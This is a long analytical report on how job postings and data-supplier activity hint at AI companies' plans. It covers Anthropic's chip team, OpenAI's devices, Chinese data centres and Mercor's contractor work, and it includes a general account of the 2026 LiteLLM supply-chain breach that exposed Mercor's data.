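The listing appeared after the press had reported the news, but it contained details the reports lacked. Anthropic (2026) wanted people from eight areas of chip development, including logic design, physical layout, manufacturing technology and packaging. Applicants had to have worked on a chip that reached customers. The salary was $320,000 to $485,000.

The range of skills suggests that Anthropic wanted to understand and control most of the process, not just give a supplier a list of requirements. But it didn't plan to do everything itself. One example project is to set up the design software from scratch and then send regular releases to an outside chip company. Another is to agree with "our partner" on how to test the finished chips. TechRepublic noted that Anthropic hadn't said whether it would manufacture the processors itself, so the listing was more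 informative on this point than the company's official statement.

The listing also suggests that the design was at an early stage in August. A new engineer might write the specification for the part of the chip that does the arithmetic and defend the choice of number format. If Anthropic still had to choose a number format, it was probably a long way from a finished chip. This inference isn't very secure, because Anthropic calls these projects representative and may have written some of them only to illustrate the kind of work involved.

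Two details that Anthropic gave applicants fit later reports. It said they would be among "a small number of people covering a large surface" and would help the team learn where Claude could speed up the work. In early November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the team had 15 people and that Claude was already speeding up their design work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) also gives the team size as 15, which is fewer than two people for each of the eight areas.

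The listing was a good guide to how the team would work. It doesn't give a date for the chip or show whether the simulations advertised in July made Claude better at chip design, since the engineers could have been using an ordinary version of Claude. In a public filing, Anthropic named four families of chips it uses, all from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*.

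### OpenAI's device

The March postings suggested that OpenAI was making a portable device with a camera, and later reports agree. In July 2026 Bloomberg described a mobile smart speaker with a camera, a rechargeable battery and no screen, according to *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026). Jony Ive, formerly Apple's head of design, is working on the device with OpenAI.

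But the press had reported the main features well before March. iClarified's *OpenAI and Jony Ive Struggle With Technical Issues on Secretive AI Device* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report from October 2025 about a palm-sized device with a camera, a microphone and a speaker. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed another report in February that the speaker would come out in early 2027. These reports revealed more about the product's purpose than the postings did. The postings did specify battery power, but most people would have guessed that about a palm-sized device.

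Denain and Hutcheson also inferred that the device would run AI models on its own chip, which is still unconfirmed. They combined postings about cameras, on-device models and custom chips into a description of a single product, but OpenAI seems to be working on several, so the postings may not all be about the same one. Ive said in October 2025 that the team had 15 to 20 product ideas and was designing a "family of products", as Fortune (2025) reported. The February report mentioned a lamp as well as the speaker, and said OpenAI was considering glasses.

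OpenAI may also be developing a phone. ChannelNews' *Claims Open AI Looking To Sell 30M Jony Ive Designed Smartphones* describes one with a customised MediaTek processor and an improved imaging system, based on unconfirmed claims from suppliers. A phone would need camera engineers at least as much as a speaker would. If OpenAI wanted the camera engineer for one product and the chip for another, the combined description might not fit anything it sells.

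Such a description quickly becomes unreliable as it combines more features. If each of the three features has an 80 per cent chance of belonging to OpenAI's first device, and the chances are independent, the probability that all three belong to it is only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. The postings share a team, so the chances probably aren't independent and the true figure could be higher, but it can't be more than 80 per cent.

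The device still hasn't had a clear public test. *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from July that OpenAI planned to unveil its first product in 2026 and release it in 2027. In late November, Sen's *Why Sam Altman Needs Jony Ive to Build a Physical AI Device* still discussed what the device "could be". Sen adds that the specifications could change because of Apple's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

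Two job openings in Singapore had suggested that OpenAI was moving towards manufacturing. Sen mentions a 2026 report that OpenAI was switching from Luxshare to Foxconn as its manufacturer to release its device sooner. The report is consistent with what the openings suggested, though any company that wants to sell a device needs a manufacturer.

In mid-July customers received OpenAI's first hardware, Codex Micro, a small keypad for programmers who use the company's coding tool. OpenAI made it with Work Louder, a keyboard company. None of the hints that Denain and Hutcheson found pointed to it, perhaps because OpenAI had little need to hire for a simple product made with an experienced partner.

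### OpenAI's server chip and the other American hints

OpenAI's 21 chip openings were for a different project from the consumer device. In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for serving language models. The postings accurately pointed to the chip programme, but it was hardly a secret. Denain and Hutcheson treated it as an existing effort, and The Information dates Broadcom's involvement to 2024.

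The number of openings didn't show how close the chip was. SiliconANGLE reports that the design took nine months, with AI doing some of the work, so most of it was probably finished by March. A company that had just started designing a chip might have advertised just as many jobs. Some of the 21 jobs may have been for a later chip.

The March article contained several other hints, some easier to disprove than others. Google DeepMind had two openings for work on glasses, and one suggested that users would control them mainly by voice. Its nine robotics openings suggested a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Both hints are specific enough to test against a product.

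OpenAI's robotics postings were less specific. They described large-scale training of robots in simulation, and suggested that some robots might have soft parts or coverings and that production was increasing. A company can do this kind of research for years before it sells a robot, so the lack of a product after nine months doesn't count against this interpretation of the postings.

Other hints were almost impossible to prove wrong. Anthropic wanted a product manager to create entirely new kinds of products, which would fit almost anything it did next. OpenAI had two openings for social products at the "incubation" stage, meaning it was still trying out ideas. If it launched any app with a social feature, the hint would look correct, and if it dropped the ideas, outsiders might never hear about it. The opening for a jobs platform was more specific, describing a service that would train people,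 certify their skills and match them with employers.

### Data centres in China

The June postings from Chinese start-ups required less guesswork, because MiniMax and Moonshot AI said outright that they were building their own data centres. The postings show what the companies intended to build, but not how much computing power they would get or when.

DeepSeek's job opening in Inner Mongolia revealed more about where the project was than what it was. Wu and colleagues noted that people were already sharing a related posting on X, and by August Bloomberg had reported a plan for a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia.

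DeepSeek's data centre is the best candidate for a case in which outsiders first learned the news from job postings. A company hiring on-site staff has to say where the site is. But an operations job can also involve rented machines, and the posting didn't indicate the centre's size. The later report describes a plan, so DeepSeek may not build a centre of that size.

### What company accounts confirm

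MiniMax earns its revenue mainly from consumers and Z.ai from businesses, which matches the split in their sales postings. The postings didn't predict this, though, because they date from June 2026 and the revenue figures from 2025 and earlier. Wu and colleagues give no revenue figures for Moonshot AI, whose openings were also mostly for marketing, so the inference from its postings remains unchecked.

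Job locations are harder to interpret. MiniMax had 16 openings in San Francisco and others in ten more places outside mainland China, from Tokyo to Mexico City. That fits its accounts, which show that 73 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from abroad. But some of the San Francisco jobs may have been in research, and those would be weak evidence of where its customers are.

Z.ai was also hiring people to expand in the United States and win customers among the world's 500 largest companies, but only 9.8 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from abroad. The postings make more sense as a statement of what Z.ai hopes to do than as a description of its current business. Its 2026 accounts will show whether the foreign share has risen.

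Nobody could check the American developers in the same way in March, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published its revenue by region. About half of each company's sales openings were in the United States (52 per cent at Anthropic and 55 per cent at OpenAI), and Denain and Hutcheson inferred that the country was both companies' main market. But sales jobs could also be concentrated there because the managers are there.

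### How often the postings came first

The table compares the hints that have a reported outcome. The dates in the second column are those of the count or the posting.

| Hint | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | Earliest other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has no chip openings, so it isn't developing chips | March 2026 | Out of date by April; team confirmed on 5 August | Reuters, 10 April 2026 |
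| Anthropic wants Claude to learn chip testing | 13 July 2026 | Chip team confirmed three weeks later | Reuters, 10 April 2026 |
| Anthropic wants experienced chip engineers | By 5 August 2026 | Confirmed; 15 people by November | Reuters, 10 April 2026 |
| OpenAI is making a portable device with a camera | March 2026 | Supported by press reports, but not by a launch | Financial Times, October 2025 |
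| The device will run AI on its own chip | March 2026 | Unconfirmed | None known |
| OpenAI is designing server chips | March 2026 | Jalapeño unveiled in June | Already known; Broadcom involved since 2024 |
| DeepSeek is expanding in Inner Mongolia | June 2026 | Press report of a one-gigawatt plan | Bloomberg, by August 2026 |
| MiniMax sells to consumers and Z.ai to businesses | June 2026 | Matches revenue figures | Accounts for 2025 |

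In most of these cases, press reports or the accounts came before the job postings. Reporters can talk to employees and suppliers while a company is still deciding what to do, but a job posting usually appears after it has decided to hire. Only DeepSeek's posting may have come before the press reports, and the inference about the device's chip would be a second case if it turns out to be right.

The table doesn't measure a success rate. It leaves out OpenAI's robots, social products and jobs platform, DeepMind's glasses and humanoid robot, and the data centres of MiniMax and Moonshot AI. None of the hints in the table are about a product that a company clearly abandoned, but this is weak evidence that such hints are rare, because companies announce products but seldom say when they stop working on one.

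People are also more likely to remember the conclusions that proved right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts draw 100 conclusions from postings and 40 are right. If the press later covers half of the right ones but only a tenth of the wrong ones, a reader of that coverage would see 20 successes and 6 failures. The success rate would appear to be $20/26 \approx 77$ per cent instead of 40 per cent.

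The same problem affects the Anthropic case in the other direction. The case stands out because the company had no chip postings and then built a chip team. Many other companies had no chip postings and never designed a chip, and articles don't cover them. The Anthropic case shows that a lack of postings can mislead, but not how often it does.

A fair test would need a complete list of predictions, each with a deadline and a probability, written before anyone knew the results. Denain and Hutcheson published their interpretations of the postings in March, so nobody can leave out the ones that turn out wrong. But they gave no deadlines or probabilities, which always lets an analyst say that a product that hasn't appeared is just late.

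## What data suppliers and model-hosting companies reveal

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind get many of their data labelers through suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Turing, Handshake and Scale AI. A developer that wants to improve its model at radiology can keep this off its own careers page, but its supplier still has to recruit radiologists, and the supplier's job postings may reveal the work.

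Much of the public evidence concerns Mercor. According to Contrary Research, experts on Mercor create a profile, browse open positions by fit, pay or date, and then have a 20-minute video interview with an AI agent. A rival's employee could presumably sign up and browse the same positions.

The size of a supplier's network reveals very little. Contrary Research counts over 30,000 experts in Mercor's network, in fields such as investment banking, medicine and law, while Mercor (2026) puts the number at nearly five million. The larger figure probably includes everyone who has ever registered. Neither figure shows how many lawyers, for example, are working this month, which would be more useful to a rival.

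Mercor also keeps its clients' names from the experts it hires, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human*, which cites New York Magazine. Some of those experts have still described the work itself in detail.

### What contractors' projects show

El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes the work of a school social worker in Tampa who found Mercor through LinkedIn in 2025. The social worker's team writes instructions for a model to do specific social work tasks, based on made-up cases. One task is to write the social history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan. The case file contains notes from interviews with a parent and the pupil, a review of school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and another adds more information. The social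 worker's team has 40 people, and the whole project has hundreds.

A rival who reads this learns which skill the client cares about, what a task looks like and how Mercor divides the work, but not who the client is or whether the cases will train a model or only test one. Mercor sells work for both purposes, and a contractor might do the same tasks for either. A project with hundreds of people is more likely to be for training, since a test usually needs far fewer cases.

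Guessing the client is also hard. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by The Information that about 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from model developers. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If these three supplied all of that revenue in equal shares, an outsider who guessed one of them would be right about 30 per cent of the time. The real odds are probably a little worse, because newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab are clients too.

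Another project, codenamed Musen, is known to have been for Meta. Business Insider reported that in November 2025 Mercor told thousands of contractors that this large project was ending. The codename doesn't indicate the skill involved. In its email, Mercor blamed "project scope changes", which could mean that Meta had enough data, had changed its plans or wanted to spend less. Contractors said Mercor then offered them similar work for lower pay. If that work was also for Meta, then Meta hadn't lost interest in the skill.

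Outsiders know of at least two developers that want expertise in finance. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports in a footnote that OpenAI has tried to hire former investment bankers to help train models in their work. xAI has advertised for bankers under its own name. A rival would therefore learn almost nothing new from another supplier's advert for bankers. Social work is a more surprising field, so a rival would learn more from a project in it, even an anonymous one.

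Specific job titles also help show what a client wants its model to do. Kannegieter says that Mercor's experts include corporate lawyers and interventional radiologists, who treat patients using medical imaging. An advert for an interventional radiologist narrows the possibilities much more than one for a doctor, but the client could still want a model to interpret images, write reports or plan treatments, which need different data.

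### Suppliers that work for rivals

A supplier that works for several developers learns something about all their plans. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (June 2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale AI. The timing, after Scale's deal with Meta, suggests that OpenAI didn't want a supplier with close ties to Meta. But OpenAI had reportedly been reducing its work with Scale for months and relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, so the deal can't be the whole explanation.

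Changes at a supplier can also show what developers in general are buying. Scale began with large numbers of contractors who labelled text and images, then gradually added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs RL environments. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) notes that Mercor's chief executive had invested in Deeptune, so Mercor may not have bought it purely because it expected demand for environments. The purchase still fits the evidence from Epoch AI's interviews that developers want more of them.

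Suppliers can also spread know-how legally. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese developers as clients. Even if Mercor never resells one client's tasks to another, its staff will have learned how to write good tasks and spot bad ones. Epoch AI's interviewees said that managing experts and checking quality is the hard part of the work. A follower might therefore gain more from hiring an experienced supplier than from obtaining an old dataset.

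Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so its clients are mostly paying for experts' time. This supports the view that much of data gathering depends on money and management rather than new inventions.

Mercor's adverts may become less informative about model developers. The company expects these developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large companies. Its fundraising documents already list the bank Citi as a customer. Mercor could therefore be advertising for bankers on behalf of a bank that wants to test its own AI agents.

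### How hackers got into Mercor

In spring 2026 hackers stole data from Mercor after attacking first Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, and then LiteLLM, a free program that other software uses to send requests to AI models. LiteLLM's release process ran Trivy automatically.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), a post on LiteLLM's site by its two top executives, explains how attackers published two harmful versions of LiteLLM. Every step of the release process ran in the same environment, which also held the passwords for publishing new versions. LiteLLM hadn't fixed which version of Trivy to use, so the process picked up one that the attackers had tampered with, which allowed them to take the passwords.

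These versions were online for about 40 minutes on 24 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They searched a user's computer for passwords and access keys and sent what they found to the attackers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says users download LiteLLM 97 million times a month. At that rate, 40 minutes would bring about 90,000 downloads, though many users would have been fetching older, safe versions. (The article dates the attack to 27 March, but LiteLLM's own date is more likely to be right.)

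Mercor was one of the companies affected. It told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor says it quickly detected and blocked the intruder, but those dates allow for almost a week of access. According to Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), the intruder reportedly used a stolen login for Mercor's private network. On 30 March the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data, and later tried to sell it.

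### What the hackers took

The hackers had an interest in exaggerating what they had, and Mercor had an interest in playing it down.

| Statement | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder downloaded data from Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| The data included some experts' sensitive personal information | Mercor | Confirmed, for "a very limited subset" of experts |
| The data came to about 4 terabytes, including source code and interview videos | The hackers | Mercor hasn't confirmed it |
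| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people | A lawsuit | Alleged |
| The data included clients' datasets and details of secret projects | Unconfirmed online reports | Mercor says the effect on customer information was "very limited" |

The court documents that repeat the figure of 4 terabytes don't confirm it. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's page, explains that the complaint took its figures from public reporting. Those reports had taken them from the hackers. Reports of the hackers' claim also differ, and Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* gives their figure as hundreds of gigabytes.

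If the larger figure is right, most of the data would be of little use to a rival developer. The hackers claimed to have 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. The videos and identity documents make up about 72 per cent of that total. Their exposure is serious for the people in them, but they contain few training methods.

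Size is a poor guide to value, though, because text takes up little space. A hundred thousand grading rubrics of 5 kilobytes each would total half a gigabyte. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that samples the hackers published appeared to include data from Slack, a messaging program. Mercor's help pages list Slack among the tools its projects can use, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, so the stolen messages may have included some project instructions.

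Mercor's main argument that the breach did limited damage is that many of its customers have contractors work on the customers' own platforms. This is plausible, but it may not cover every customer. Contractors have also alleged in lawsuits that the breach exposed screenshots of their computers, as PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports. If that is true and the screenshots showed customers' tasks, even customers who used their own platforms weren't fully protected.

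Mercor faced its first class action on 1 April and at least seven by 23 April. The suits are mostly about privacy. One accuses Mercor of sharing applicants' background checks with its partners in violation of federal rules. The plaintiffs also say that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it trained clients' models on material that might belong to other companies. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it follows the law.

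### How Mercor's clients reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days and began its own investigation. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects going. Anthropic hadn't commented publicly by 4 April.

On 25 June Mercor announced that its investigation was complete and that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". That is hard to reconcile with reports about Meta, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended its work with Mercor after a security review, and in late July the Chinese report on Mercor's finances said that Meta still hadn't returned.

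Clients' decisions are useful evidence because Mercor gave each client findings about that client's data that outsiders haven't seen. Meta's departure suggests it considered the risk serious, although it had already ended a large project with Mercor the previous autumn and may have needed the company less. The other developers' decision to buy more suggests that they found little damage or couldn't easily replace Mercor. Investors don't seem to have been deterred either, since Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

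### Whether rivals could use the data

Kannegieter, a law student who has worked at a machine learning start-up, argues that Chinese developers will surely try to get such data. The hackers were allegedly asking $1 million for a non-exclusive copy. Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, so the price would be a bargain if the copy contained even one day's usable work. Mercor's later revenue supports this estimate, since two-thirds of the $614 million it earned in the first half of 2026 comes to about $2.3 million a day.

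But Kannegieter concedes that nobody outside knows how much training data the hackers took, if any. The argument that Chinese developers would want it is based on accusations that they distilled American models, and Kannegieter gives no evidence that any of them bought this data.

How useful the data would be depends on its form. A task that runs inside a client's copy of an office program is hard to use without that copy. Tasks at the right difficulty for a frontier model may also be too hard for a follower's model to learn from. Written answers by experts would be easier to use, because a developer can use them directly for supervised fine-tuning. Rubrics might be even more valuable, since they show what another developer considers a good answer.

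A follower can also get similar data legally, by hiring its own experts or going to a Chinese supplier such as Datatang or Dataocean AI. Stolen data would save it time and money and might reveal what a competitor is working on, but the follower could probably have made the same data itself eventually.

Kannegieter argues that the US government should help suppliers protect themselves, as the National Security Agency already does for defence contractors, and that it should enforce export controls more strictly, because chips matter more if rivals can copy the data. The case for helping suppliers holds even if this breach exposed nothing useful, since a later breach might.

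### Companies that host models

Job postings at companies that host open-weight models are less likely to reveal secrets. Independent hosts such as Baseten and Novita can use methods that the models' developers have published. A posting for engineers with experience in SGLang, or in running prefill and decoding on separate chips, would suggest that the host uses these public methods or wants to. It wouldn't show whether the host has private improvements, or how OpenAI or Anthropic serve their models.

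Epoch AI's two counts covered ten developers and no independent hosts, so they can't show which serving skills the hosts are looking for. Hosts' measured prices and speeds are better evidence than job postings, because they show what a company's engineers have achieved rather than what the company wants from its next hire.

LiteLLM, which passes requests to models that other companies run, ended its post about the March attack with two job openings, one for a security engineer and one for an engineer to keep the release process secure. Readers of the post could tell why LiteLLM was hiring, but without that context the same openings would fit almost any software company.

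The same applies to serving models. ByteDance revealed which chips it uses by asking for an engineer who knew TensorRT-LLM, but a host that openly sells access to DeepSeek's models on Nvidia chips would reveal very little by asking for the same skill.
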